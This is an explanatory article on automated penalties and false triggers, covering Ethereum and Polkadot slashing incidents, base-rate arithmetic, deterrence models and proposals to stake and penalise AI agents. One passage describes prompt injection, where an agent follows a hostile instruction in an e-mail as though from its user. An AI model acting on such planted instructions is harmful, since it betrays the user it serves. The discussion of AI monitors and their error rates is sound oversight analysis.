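# Automated Penalties for AI Agents and the Problem of False Triggers

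## How automated penalties work and how they can be triggered wrongly

An automated penalty is a loss that software imposes when it records that a preset condition has been met. The loss can be money, access to a service, or standing, such as a reputation score, and no person decides the individual case. Blockchain networks have used such penalties for years. Researchers now propose or test them for AI agents, which are language models that repeatedly choose an action, such as sending an email or a payment, and read the result before choosing the next. The main difficulty is the false trigger, in which the software penalizes an agent that did not commit the wrong the penalty is meant for.

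### Deposit, observation, trigger, loss

A blockchain is a ledger kept in identical copies on many computers, none of which is in charge. It can also hold programs, called smart contracts, that move money according to their code. Collecting a fine from an anonymous stranger is hard, so participants usually deposit a stake (also called a bond) in advance, and the software freezes it. Someone or something then observes the participant's conduct. If the observation matches the condition in the rules, that match is the trigger, and the software takes part or all of the stake. On blockchains, taking the stake is called slashing.

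Penalties on the blockchain Tezos follow all four steps. Its validators deposit a stake and sign statements about which transactions are valid. Double signing means signing two conflicting statements where the rules allow only one, and it is an offence on both Tezos and the larger network Ethereum. According to *Canonical LST* (2026), a design for pooling deposits on Tezos, a denunciation can enter the ledger during the cycle of the faulty block or the cycle after it. At the end of that window, the protocol slashes the frozen stake. For one form of double signing, the penalty is small for an isolated case and larger when many validators do it at once, presumably because a lone case looks like an accident. People who put money into the pool share the loss, even though they signed nothing. If 1,000 coins back 1,000 pool tokens and a slashing destroys 20 coins, the value of each token falls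 to 0.98 of a coin.

Double signing leaves evidence in the ledger, but many other conditions concern the outside world, which a blockchain program cannot access directly. For these, the program relies on an oracle, a service that supplies facts such as prices or election results. Some systems accept a posted claim as true unless somebody disputes it within a fixed period, called the optimistic challenge window.

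Triggers differ a good deal in how certain their evidence is, sometimes within one system. *Proof of Useful Attestation* (2026), a proposed blockchain design, adds three offences to the usual ones. The first is including a statement whose signature does not verify, which any honest validator can check. The second is censorship, inferred from a statistically unusual choice of what to include. The third is inflating one's reputation through accomplices, inferred from heuristics about who deals with whom. The penalties rise in that order, so the heaviest is based on the least certain evidence.

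The main argument for automating punishment is that it makes threats credible. A landlord who threatens to sue over a small debt may drop the matter once she sees the lawyer's fees, and a tenant who expects this has little reason to worry. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) models networks in which strangers supply storage, wireless coverage or computing for pay. In classical models of such relationships, the punisher must find it worthwhile to carry out the punishment. Smart contracts slash deposits automatically, "eliminating the credibility problem entirely", as Qazi puts it. That seems right, but the landlord's hesitation would also have helped a tenant who owed nothing, whereas a program applies the penalty without hesitation unless its designers build in a delay or a veto.

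### Mistaken, provoked and contested triggers

Doubtful triggers come in three kinds. A mistaken trigger results from error, as when a speed camera misreads a muddy number plate and the fine goes to the owner of another car. A provoked trigger is one that someone else causes on purpose. For example, a shopper slips an unpaid item into a stranger's bag, and the stranger sets off the alarm at the door. A contested trigger rests on disputed facts or rules. If a landlord keeps the deposit because of a worn carpet and the tenant calls it ordinary wear, a better photograph of the carpet would not settle the dispute.

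Someone can provoke a penalty against an AI agent by manipulating the agent itself. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe prompt injection, in which an agent reads a hostile instruction, in an e-mail for example, and follows it as though its user had given it. They argue that a monitor should judge the agent's actions regardless of where the danger began. This makes sense for stopping harm, since nobody can take back stolen data. But when the same judgment triggers a penalty, it is open to dispute whether the agent should lose its stake for an act that somebody else brought about.

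*Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. The protocol quarantines agents classed as broken, which limits their influence without counting towards permanent restriction, and lets them return once repaired. It also sets a ceiling on how often honest or broken agents receive serious sanctions. The paper argues informally for this ceiling on the grounds that violations must accumulate within a window of 50 rounds, broken agents go to quarantine instead, and a later diagnosis can reverse a sanction. These protections depend heavily on telling broken agents from malicious ones.

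### Why rare violations produce mostly false penalties

Suppose software monitors 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are violations. Its detector catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else (the false-positive rate). It catches 95 violations. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 innocent actions, which is about 1,000. If every flag brings a penalty, the share of penalties that fall on the guilty is

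$$\frac{95}{95 + 1{,}000} \approx 9\%.$$

Even if every violation were caught, the share would still be about 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to nearly half.

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm without considering how rare the thing it detects is. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would make a third of the alarms false. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson worried that the security officer would learn to ignore the alarms. Software that slashes on every alarm keeps doing so however many are false, so each false alarm penalizes someone innocent.

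Published tests of detectors can mislead on this point. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in deployment but common in a benchmark built to study it, so they avoid scores that depend on its frequency and report how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless runs. That rate is reasonable when a flag sends a run to a human reviewer. But if every flag led to the loss of a stake, a 10% rate across a million harmless runs would result in about 100,000 wrongful penalties.

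Small error rates also add up over many actions. At a false-flag rate of 0.1% per action, an honest agent that takes 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. In practice, they cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity, for catching calls in which an agent leaks information. The threshold was meant to flag 5% of harmless calls. Independent errors would have put at least one flag in about 69% of episodes, but the actual figure was 59% because some episodes had several. Clustering therefore leaves some agents with no false flags and others with repeated ones, who face harsher penalties where penalties escalate.

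An obvious fix is to add a second detector and penalise an action only when both flag it. Suppose the second detector has the same error rates as the first, and their errors are independent. Both would then flag about 90 of the violations and one innocent action, so about 99% of penalties would be for real violations. But if the second detector repeats half of the first one's false flags, about 500 innocent actions would still be penalised, and only about 15% of penalties would be for real violations.

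There is good evidence that AI models do repeat each other's mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. To measure how many independent votes a panel of $k$ judges is worth, Kohli used

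$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}},$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391 the answer is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges would have been expected to fail together on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. One might suspect that some items were simply hard for everybody, but in Kohli's main analysis shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

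Other tests also found that AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth only 3.51 independent ones, and 2.89 on a set of safety comparisons. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models, so using different models makes errors somewhat more independent. On questions of law, where contested triggers are likely to arise, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

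A second check can still help. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, announced that an automated classifier would by default judge the actions of the company's coding agent on most of its plans. gu-log (2026), a website summarising Anthropic's figures, gives a false-positive rate of 8.5% for the first stage of this check and 0.4% for the full process, measured on 10,000 real actions. The full-process rate is much lower, but it is still four times the rate in the worked example. It is tolerable mainly because a false positive there blocks one action and nobody loses a deposit. A second check can also miss real violations. In *Pre-Crime for Agents*, requiring the probe and a text classifier to agree meant that, at strict thresholds, the system discarded leaks that the probe alone would have caught.

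### The penalty that deters and the participant who leaves

How large must a penalty be? Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from spending their time and resources otherwise. For someone indifferent to risk, deterrence then requires

$$p \times f > g,$$

where $p$ is the probability of detection and punishment, $f$ the penalty and $g$ the gain. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters like a certain loss of $100, in the example of Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*. Detection costs money and a higher fine costs little, which makes it tempting to detect rarely and punish hard. The same formula offers one reason for the rising penalties in *Proof of Useful Attestation*: an offence that is harder to detect needs a bigger threat.

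The condition changes once innocent people can lose too. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, consider people whom the authorities have already detected, and write $\varepsilon_A$ for the chance of wrongly acquitting a guilty one and $\varepsilon_C$ for the chance of wrongly convicting an innocent one. An offender expects to pay $p(1-\varepsilon_A)f$ and a law-abiding person $p\,\varepsilon_C f$. Only the difference deters, so the condition becomes

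$$p\,(1 - \varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_C)\,f > g.$$

Wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions weaken deterrence equally, but wrongful convictions also discourage people from taking part in a useful activity at all.

Qazi's model has the same structure. The penalty must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the detection gap, which is the probability that a cheat fails an audit minus the probability that an honest provider does. The table shows what happens as false triggers become more common, assuming that cheating gains 10 per period, a cheat has a 25% chance of being caught, and honest work earns 4 more than the next-best use of the same equipment.

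| Honest providers flagged | Penalty needed | Expected loss of an honest provider | What is left of the 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 15% | 100 | 15 | −11 |
| 25% | no penalty works | – | – |

Frequent false triggers narrow the gap between how often cheats and honest providers fail, so the penalty must be larger, and honest providers also pay it more often. When the false-trigger rate is above about 7%, honest providers do better by leaving. At 15%, the penalty still removes the advantage of cheating, but nobody has reason to join the network. In the last row, cheats and honest providers fail equally often, and Qazi proves that no stake, however large, can then enforce compliance through a plain pass-or-fail audit.

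A network can keep honest providers by paying them more. In Qazi's model, the reward must cover the provider's costs, its outside option, the cost of locking up capital and the expected loss from false triggers. The network can also replace part of the stake with the threat of lower future pay. Auditing less often is of limited help. Halving the audits halves the false triggers, but if the stake is the only deterrent, the network must double it to keep the same deterrence. The honest provider's expected loss is then unchanged, because it is wrongly penalized half as often but loses twice as much each time.

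Risk-averse people give extra weight to larger losses. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants chose whether to steal from one another under different chances of judicial error. Punishing the innocent weakened deterrence more than acquitting the guilty did. The difference disappeared when the researchers held the expected-utility gain from stealing constant, so risk aversion can explain it without a special aversion to injustice. Whether the same difference would appear with AI agents depends on how their operators, or the models themselves, respond to risk.

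Henrik Lando, a professor of law and economics at Copenhagen Business School, objects that convicting the wrong person need not weaken deterrence. Someone who decides against robbing a bank may still be convicted of a robbery that another person committed, but he would face the same risk if he robbed a bank himself, so the risk gives him no reason to do it. The objection is weaker when the error is about what was done rather than who did it, as when a detector misreads an agent's own harmless transaction. It also doesn't address the participation problem, because a risk that everyone in a network faces is still a reason not to join.

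The people who do the checking face the same arithmetic. In *TRUST* (2026), a design for auditing AI services, human auditors earn a reward $R$ for a correct vote and risk losing $P$ for an incorrect one. An honest auditor with error rate $\varepsilon$ expects

$$(1-\varepsilon)R - \varepsilon\,P\,p_{\text{slash}},$$

where $p_{\text{slash}}$ is the chance that an incorrect vote leads to slashing. With a reward of 1, a penalty of 10 and an even chance of slashing, an auditor who errs one time in ten gains 0.4 per vote, and one who errs one time in five loses 0.2. Each error also lowers the auditor's reputation, which raises the chance of slashing for the next. A vote counts as correct when it matches the consensus, so an auditor who is right against a mistaken majority pays as well.

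## Ethereum's penalty for double signing and the slashings of September 2025

Ethereum began slashing validators automatically in December 2020, when the chain they maintain went live. The evidence for double signing is about as strong as evidence can be, but nearly all known cases were accidents.

### Two signatures from one key

On Ethereum, a validator is an identity with a secret key and a deposit in ether (ETH), the network's currency. One company may operate thousands of validators. The network divides time into 12-second slots, and 32 slots make an epoch. In each slot, one validator proposes and signs a block of transactions. Every validator also signs one attestation per epoch. This vote names one block as the latest and links an earlier checkpoint in the ledger (the source) to a later one (the target). Enough votes for the same links make the history behind them final.

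eth2book's *Part 2*, from an online book on Ethereum by Benjamin Edgington, sets out the slashable acts. They come down to three:

- signing two different blocks for the same slot;
- signing two different attestations with the same target, even if they differ only in the latest block they name;
- signing an attestation that "surrounds" another, for example one that links epochs 10 and 13 when the validator has also linked epochs 11 and 12.

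In each case, the validator contradicts something it has already signed. Software that works as intended never does this.

A validator computes each signature from its secret key and the message. Anyone can check the signature against the matching public key, and nobody can feasibly forge it without the secret key. The two signed messages are therefore enough to prove double signing. The next block's proposer can include them, and the penalty applies once the other validators' software has checked them. Nobody has to trust a witness or an oracle, and a false accusation fails the check.

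Evidence of this quality is necessary because validators sign so many attestations. A million validators, each signing once every 6.4 minutes, produce about 225 million a day. A detector with the 0.1% false-positive rate from the previous section's example would flag about 225,000 innocent ones daily.

Theorists call the underlying guarantee accountable safety. According to *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024), if the network accepts contradictory histories, a cryptographic proof can identify at least a certain number of violators, with only a negligible probability of identifying an honest validator. "Honest" here means following the protocol, so a validator that signs twice because of its operator's mistake still counts as a violator.

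The two signatures also don't show who was using the key. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) considers an attacker who threatens to force a slashing unless the owner pays. If the attacker carried out the threat, the evidence of double signing would be valid even though the attacker had deliberately triggered the penalty.

Most violations are detected quickly. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) found that 81% of slashings up to May 2023 occurred within ten slots, or two minutes, of the offence. The reward for reporting is small, at 1/4096 of the offender's stake. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* explains that a larger reward would encourage false reports and spam. Edgington adds that only one person needs to look for evidence, and that volunteers have done so until now.

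### What a slashed validator loses

The Pectra upgrade changed the penalties in May 2025, and many descriptions still give the old figures. The current figures are in Ethereum's official specification, *Electra -- The Beacon Chain*.

Once a block contains the evidence, the validator immediately loses 1/4096 of its stake, which is about 0.0078 ETH for the minimum stake of 32 ETH and 0.5 ETH for the maximum of 2,048 ETH. The protocol also forces the validator to leave the network and holds its remaining stake for at least 8,192 epochs, or about 36 days. During the wait, the validator loses money as if it were failing to vote, even if it votes. Figment's *Beyond the Basics* puts this cost at about 0.05 ETH, apparently for a 32 ETH stake. For an isolated lapse, the wait therefore costs about six times as much as the initial penalty. Edgington likens these losses to "kicking a man when he's down"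 and considers them excessive.

The extra loss comes halfway through the wait, about 18 days after the slashing. Its size depends on how much stake the protocol slashed in the 18 days before and the 18 days after:

$$\text{extra loss} = \min\left(B,\ \frac{3SB}{T}\right)$$

Here $B$ is the validator's own stake, $S$ is all the stake slashed in that period, including its own, and $T$ is the total stake of active validators. Chorus One's *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade* counted 1,069,029 active validators, which makes $T$ about 34.2 million ETH at 32 ETH each. If the protocol slashes 40 validators of that size, $S$ is 1,280 ETH, and each of them loses a further

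$$\frac{3 \times 1{,}280 \times 32}{34{,}208{,}928} \approx 0.0036 \text{ ETH}.$$

If the protocol slashes a third of all stake, $3S$ equals $T$ and the extra loss equals $B$, so every validator involved loses everything.

| Stake slashed in the period | Extra loss of a 32 ETH validator |
|---|---|
| 40 validators (0.004% of all stake) | 0.0036 ETH |
| 1% of all stake | 0.96 ETH |
| 5% | 4.8 ETH |
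| 20% | 19.2 ETH |
| One third or more | 32 ETH |

The maximum penalty applies when at least one third of the stake is slashed, because that is the smallest share that can make two contradictory histories final. Each history needs votes from two thirds of the stake, so at least a third must have voted for both.

The formula penalises a shared mistake as heavily as a conspiracy, partly by design. *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues for penalising failures that happen together, including accidental ones. A large operator's mistake is likely to repeat across all its validators, even if the operator has split its stake among nominally separate accounts. The extra loss therefore gives operators a reason not to grow too large. But if a fault in widely used software made a third of all validators sign twice, those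 validators would lose their whole stake even though nobody had attacked the network.

Before Pectra, small accidents cost much more. According to Rated, the initial loss for a 32 ETH validator rose from 0.25 ETH to 0.5 and then to 1 ETH before Pectra cut it to 0.0078. The penalty was cut because Pectra also let operators merge many validators into one with up to 2,048 ETH. At the old rate of 1/32, a single error on a validator with the full 2,048 ETH would have cost 64 ETH immediately. A design note posted under the name mikeneuder argued for keeping penalties high for critical attacks without deterring operators from merging validators, which helps the network.

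The old formula for the extra loss rounded down to a whole ETH, so 40 small validators would have paid nothing extra. Even so, *Playing it Safe*, an article on the upgrade, puts the old total for one small validator at about 1.05 ETH. Under the current rules, the same validator in a group of 40 would lose about 0.06 ETH. The penalty for mass double signing is as severe as before.

### The two incidents of 10 September 2025

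Four months after the upgrade, the protocol slashed 40 validators in one day. All of them used SSV Network, which splits a validator's key among several operators (Cryptonewz, *Ethereum Rare Mass Slashing Event Linked to Operator Issues*, 2025). SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) gives the sequence of events.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:51 | SSV's monitoring detects the slashing of a single validator |
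| 12:00 | Staff confirm that the alert is genuine |
| 13:17 | Monitoring detects a second wave, of 39 validators |
| 13:25 | Staff establish that all 39 belong to one group, run by the same four operators |
| 13:38 | SSV contacts their owner, Ankr, a company that offers staking services |
| 13:45 | Ankr acknowledges the problem and shuts down the affected operators |
| 15:44 | Ankr confirms the cause |

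During internal maintenance, Ankr had mistakenly started a parallel copy of its validators outside SSV. Both copies had working keys, so both voted. In CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*, Ethereum developer Preston Van Loon described how this leads to a slashing. Two machines may have different versions of the chain at a given moment, and each signs its own version. SSV's division of keys among operators could not prevent this, because the second copy was running outside SSV.

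Ankr shut its operators down 28 minutes after the second wave began, and confirming the cause took another two hours. By then its validators had taken the initial loss and were exiting the network. Operators have no chance to explain what happened before the protocol penalizes them.

The cause of the single slashing at 11:51 is less clear. The public ledger contained two conflicting attestations from that validator, but SSV's own logs recorded only one signature. SSV concluded that the other had come from outside its system and asked the owner for details. Cryptonewz reported that the validators in this incident had moved from another staking company, Allnodes, two months earlier, and that investigators suspected a second setup. SSV's account does not settle the cause. Ankr's admission supports SSV's conclusion about the 39 validators, but the main evidence about the single one is SSV's logs,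 and SSV has an interest in clearing its own software. EthStaker (2025), a community group, also blamed operator error in a notice that day, but referred readers to SSV for the details.

Press reports of the losses were confused. Cryptonewz wrote that one validator with 2,020 ETH at stake had lost around 0.3 ETH, or about $1,300. AMBCrypto gave 0.3 ETH as the loss of each validator, and CryptoSlate calculated that the total could exceed $52,000 if the others had lost as much. Under the official rule, a validator with 2,020 ETH at stake immediately loses about 0.49 ETH, so the reported 0.3 ETH looks too low for that validator. A validator with 32 ETH at stake immediately loses only 0.0078 ETH. If all 39 of Ankr's validators had stakes of that size, their losses over the full 36 days would come to about 2.4 ETH, or roughly $10,000.

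The keys did sign conflicting attestations, so the trigger was factually correct, but there is no sign that anybody was attacking the network. The mistake was the operator's, whereas when a speed camera misreads a number plate, the detector is at fault. Whether to call this a false trigger depends on what the penalty is meant to punish. It was false if the penalty is meant for attacks on the chain, but not if it is meant for running one key in two places, which Ankr did.

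Ethereum's designers meant slashing to deter more than attacks. Edgington writes that it applies to behaviour that could be part of an attack. He also cites a design document by Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, which says the penalty for proposing two blocks is specifically meant to discourage operators from running a main and a backup machine at the same time.

On that view, the initial penalty is a reasonable charge for carelessness. The extra penalty is harder to defend when the cause is an accident, because its size reflects the danger of an attack. Ankr had too few validators for the extra penalty to matter much. An operator with 5% of all stake that made the same mistake on every validator at once would lose 15% of its stake to the extra penalty, or about 257,000 ETH, worth more than $1 billion at that day's price.

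### How many slashings punished an attack

Earlier slashings suggest that Ankr's case was typical. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* found 248 slashings up to 15 May 2023, 230 for attestations and 18 for blocks. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* gives a total of 414 by February 2024, out of about 1,174,000 validators that had ever made a deposit, and says that, as far as the company knows, operational errors caused all of them. By September 2025 the total was 525, according to data cited by CryptoSlate. Many of the slashings happened in large groups. In November 2023, for example, nearly 100 validators linked to Bitcoin Suisse lost almost $200,000 in total.

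Edgington traces all but one of the known cases to operators who ran the same keys on two machines, perhaps in a misguided attempt to stay online. In the exception, a validator attacked a relay, a service that passes blocks from specialist builders to validators. The trigger detects double signing almost perfectly, but with only one known attack in roughly 500 slashings, anyone who had inferred an attack from it would nearly always have been wrong.

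There are two reasons to be careful with that figure. First, much of what outsiders know about the causes comes from the operators, who would rather admit to a blunder than to an attack. Second, attacks may be rare because the penalty deters them, in which case the accidents are the visible side effect of a deterrent that works. We can't tell from the record of slashings, because deterred attacks don't appear in it. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) argues that slashing can come too late to deter coordinated double signing, because a large enough group also controls whether the ledger records the penalty.

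The penalty seems to have made operators more careful. Consensys says it never deploys the same key in two places, and its signing software records recent signatures and checks each new one against the slashing rules. Staking companies advertise that the protocol has never slashed them. This is a good argument for penalising accidents, since only the operator can prevent them.

But the same risk can keep honest participants away, as in Qazi's model. *Towards an Optimal Staking Design* (2024) adds that a smaller group of validators makes the network less secure, so the right level of slashing depends on how strongly the risk deters people from joining. Edgington argued for abolishing the old initial penalty of 1 ETH because he thought its only effect had been to punish small participants for configuration mistakes.

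### Penalties on other networks and the question of intent

The designers of other networks make similar choices, though often with less thought. *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025) surveys the networks with staked deposits among the 100 largest cryptocurrencies, plus a few smaller ones with unusual rules. It sorts the penalty triggers into harmful behaviour (double signing, conflicting attestations and leaving out transactions) and non-participation (being offline).

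The survey found 75 networks that take a percentage of the stake for double signing, and 79 that do so for being offline.

| Offence | Share of stake taken | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Double signing | 0–2% | 6 |
| | 2–4% | 2 |
| | 4–6% | 63 |
| | 6–8% | 0 |
| | 8–100% | 4 |
| Being offline | 0–0.25% | 65 |
| | More than 0.25% | 14 |

Alston and colleagues compare double signing to an employee entering a secure area without permission, which is consistent with a bad motive but doesn't prove one. Being offline is more like not turning up for work. The comparison explains why penalties for double signing are higher, but not why 63 networks set them at about 5%.

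Copying probably explains much of the cluster at 5%. Many of the networks are built with the same software kit, which comes from the Cosmos network, and Cosmos itself takes 5% for double signing. The survey found that networks with a common code base tend to have similar penalties, although similar purposes could also produce similar rules. The cluster is therefore weak evidence that 5% is the right amount. Since Pectra, Ethereum's initial penalty has been 0.024% of the stake, about 200 times smaller, and several large networks, including Cardano and Avalanche, have no automated penalty.

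Equal percentages can also mean very different sums. For a validator with the minimum stake, a fifth of the networks take about a dollar or less for double signing, while the highest penalty in the survey was $375,600. A rule that deters strongly on one network may therefore have almost no deterrent effect when copied to another.

Human judgement plays little part in penalties on most of these networks. The main exception in the survey is Q. Its constitution fixes the conditions for a penalty, but participants known as root nodes decide whether to propose one and how large it should be. Many of them have revealed their identities. A few other networks can delay or cancel penalties.

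Alston and colleagues argue against penalising only deliberate double signing, even though most cases are accidental and such a rule might seem fairer. Real attackers hide their motives, so the rule would let some of them escape and would catch some innocent operators. Validators are pseudonymous, so it is hard to assemble the kind of record courts use to infer intent. Courts also rely on judges with wide discretion, which blockchains are designed to do without. Users may not care whether carelessness or malice caused a failure.

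Ankr's case supports the argument about hidden motives. Ankr gave a credible explanation within hours, but an attacker whose attempt had failed could have given the same one. If maintenance errors were excused, every attacker would claim to have made one.

The argument is less convincing about the size of the penalty. Ethereum already adjusts the size regardless of motive, using the amount of stake slashed around the same time as a rough measure of the danger. This works well for a hobbyist who runs two machines by mistake, but badly for a large company that makes one error on thousands of validators. In the company's case, somebody could look into the cause during the 18 days before the extra loss, but Ethereum uses that delay only to count other slashings.

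Alston and colleagues expect automated penalties to spread to AI agents, and they mention one agent that had already accumulated enough ETH to become an Ethereum validator. They caution that an agent will pursue whatever objective its developers gave it, so a penalty affects its choices only if that objective accounts for the loss.

They also see a problem with rules fixed in advance, because people use agents for decisions that nobody can fully specify ahead of time. It is often hard to tell afterwards whether an agent broke a rule or used its judgement properly. In their example, an agent finds a very profitable bet on falling prices that might also harm the wider market or expose the agent's owner to legal liability. Double signing is an easier case because a validator never has a good reason to do it, so a rule that ignores intent will at worst punish a careless validator. A large bet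 on falling prices is often legitimate, and a trigger that ignored the reasons for it would also penalise agents that had done their job well.

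## Penalties that can be cancelled or appealed: Polkadot, restaking and account suspensions

Ethereum takes the money as soon as the two signatures are in the ledger, and nobody can appeal. The blockchain Polkadot punishes the same offence on the same kind of evidence, but waits 27 days before taking any money, during which a vote can cancel the penalty. Voters have used this power several times, mostly after faulty software made honest validators break the rules.

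### Polkadot's 27-day wait

On Polkadot, nominators put their own coins (DOT) behind validators they trust and share the rewards. The two groups of offences described in Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes* are double signing and voting wrongly on whether a block is valid. Vouching for an invalid block costs the whole stake, according to the penalty table in Kusama's *Offenses & Slashes on Polkadot*.

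For double signing, the share of the stake that each offender loses depends on how many validators, $x$, offend out of a total of $n$:

$$\min\left(\left(\frac{3x}{n}\right)^2,\ 1\right)$$

If all validators have equal stakes, this is the square of the share that Ethereum takes as its extra loss. Squaring a fraction makes it smaller, so validators lose much less on Polkadot when an accident affects only a few of them. If a third of validators attack, they lose their entire stake on either network.

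| Share of validators that offend | Ethereum's extra loss | Polkadot's slash |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.09% |
| 5% | 15% | 2.25% |
| 20% | 60% | 36% |
| One third | 100% | 100% |

The ledger then lists the slash as "unapplied" for 27 days. According to Subsquare, a website for following Polkadot's votes, holders of the coin can cancel it through a voting track called StakingAdmin. The network is still protected at once. Under the rules in *Validator Disabling*, from Parity, the company that develops Polkadot's main software, a slashed validator may not produce blocks for one era (about a day on Polkadot), even if the slash is 0%. KIRA, a smaller network, separates suspensions from fines completely. Its software suspends a validator for double signing, but any fine needs a vote.

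The wait makes sense if the trigger can have several causes, and Polkadot's designers assumed it could. *Slashing mechanisms*, from Web3 Foundation, the organisation behind the network, sorts offences into four levels. The third covers conduct that is unlikely to be accidental, such as several validators contradicting themselves at once. Such conduct may be a sign of collusion, modified software, a hacked account or a bug. The foundation promises to reimburse slashings if it confirms a bug.

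### Slashes that voters cancelled

Most of the documented cancellations happened on Kusama, Polkadot's experimental sister network, which has its own coin, KSM. In July 2020 a bug crashed some validators before they had saved their latest votes to disk. When they restarted, they voted again, for a different block. Polkadot's *GRANDPA Equivocation and sysinfo Process Collection Results In Slashing on Kusama Network* reports that Kusama's council, an elected body that then handled such cases, reversed every slash the bug had caused. The conflicting signatures were as genuine as those of Ankr's validators on Ethereum, but the council also considered why the validators had signed twice.

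The answer was less clear-cut in May 2021, when 115 validators stopped sending the regular signal that shows they are online. The staking company P2P, which ran 45 of them, gives its account in *Slashing Event in Kusama*. A network-wide upgrade had overloaded machines still running the previous version of the software. A newer version fixed the problem, but it had come out only a day earlier, and the developers had labelled it low priority. P2P's monitoring had also partly failed because it depended on an outdated library. The slash would have taken about 0.6% of the stake. The council cancelled it for all 115 validators, without separating out those who could have done better.

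The largest case began on 9 December 2022. According to *Kusama Era 4543 Slashing*, a flood of disputes about block validity jammed one component of the validators' software. The affected machines stopped working but didn't fully shut down, so they didn't restart automatically and stayed offline until someone restarted them by hand. Because many validators went offline together, the protocol applied the heavier penalty for correlated failures.

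ZKValidator's newsletter from that week, *A little bit of chit chat*, puts the pending loss at 21,000 KSM, or $609,000, for around 150 validators. Bifrost (2022), a staking service, gives the same sum for 155 validators. The forum post lists about 334, so the sum may cover only some of them.

A single proposal cancelled the slashes and restarted validator selection, which had also failed. The page for *Referendum #16* records 2.26 million KSM in favour and none against. The measure took effect on 12 December, three days after the slashes, according to a later proposal, *Update elections' minimum untrusted score*.

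The vote didn't restore everything. Slashed validators missed most of the rewards for the long era that followed, which came to about 13,600 KSM, compared with 548 in a normal era. They also lost their nominators, because the software withdrew the nominations when it slashed the validators and didn't restore them when voters cancelled the slash. The same problem had occurred after the 2020 bug, when it took a software change and another vote, Referendum 24, to return the nominations. Cancelling a penalty can therefore return all the money taken and still leave damage from its side effects.

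### A wrong penalty with no waiting period

The 27-day period applies only to slashes of validators. Polkadot also penalizes "staking miners", programs that anyone can run to compute which candidates should become validators for the next era. A miner places a deposit with each selection it proposes, and the network takes the deposit if the selection scores below a fixed minimum.

On 30 June 2026 that minimum became impossible to reach. *Staking Election Stall PostMortem* (2026) traces the failure to a voter-approved rule change that let anyone remove validators who had staked less than 10,000 DOT of their own. Users promptly removed 67 of them, along with about 96.6 million DOT of nominators' backing. One part of the score is the stake behind the least-backed validator. The best possible selection now reached 666,297 DOT on that measure, below the minimum of 789,555. The network rejected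 every honest proposal, taking the deposit and reopening the process each time.

Only two miners were active. Parity ran one, which lost nearly all of its 882 DOT in four slashes within about two hours. An independent operator ran the other, and its *Reimbursement Request* documents a loss of 443.41 DOT from two slashes and their fees. That miner had been earning about 5 DOT a day, so it lost roughly three months of income that morning. The operator reported the fault within minutes of the second slash. Developers had identified the cause by mid-morning, but the vote to lower the minimum took until 3 July. A separate vote refunded the operator in full.

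The post-mortem defends the minimum because the network can't trust the miners, and without it someone could push through a bad selection that favours their own validators. The developers also considered lowering the minimum automatically when elections stall, but rejected this because an attacker could then stall elections on purpose to bring it down. They made a smaller change to the miners' software, which now checks the minimum first and doesn't submit a selection that would fail. This doesn't weaken the network's security, and it removes the most obvious way for an honest miner to lose its deposit.

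### Restaking and faults that nobody can prove

In these cases, any disagreement was about why something had happened, but restaking adds disputes about whether it happened. In restaking, one deposit secures several outside services at once, and each may slash it under its own rules. The best-known example is EigenLayer, which runs on Ethereum. Some of the services are oracles, and an oracle that reports a wrong price doesn't produce a pair of contradictory signatures that could serve as proof.

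EigenLayer first planned a global committee that could veto slashes. *There is no global veto committee on EigenLayer* explains that, in the original design, any service an operator joined could slash all the stake delegated to that operator, so a faulty rule in one service could wipe out the security of the others. The committee was meant to stop such damage before it spread, but it could take responsibility only for services it had vetted, so new services needed permission to join.

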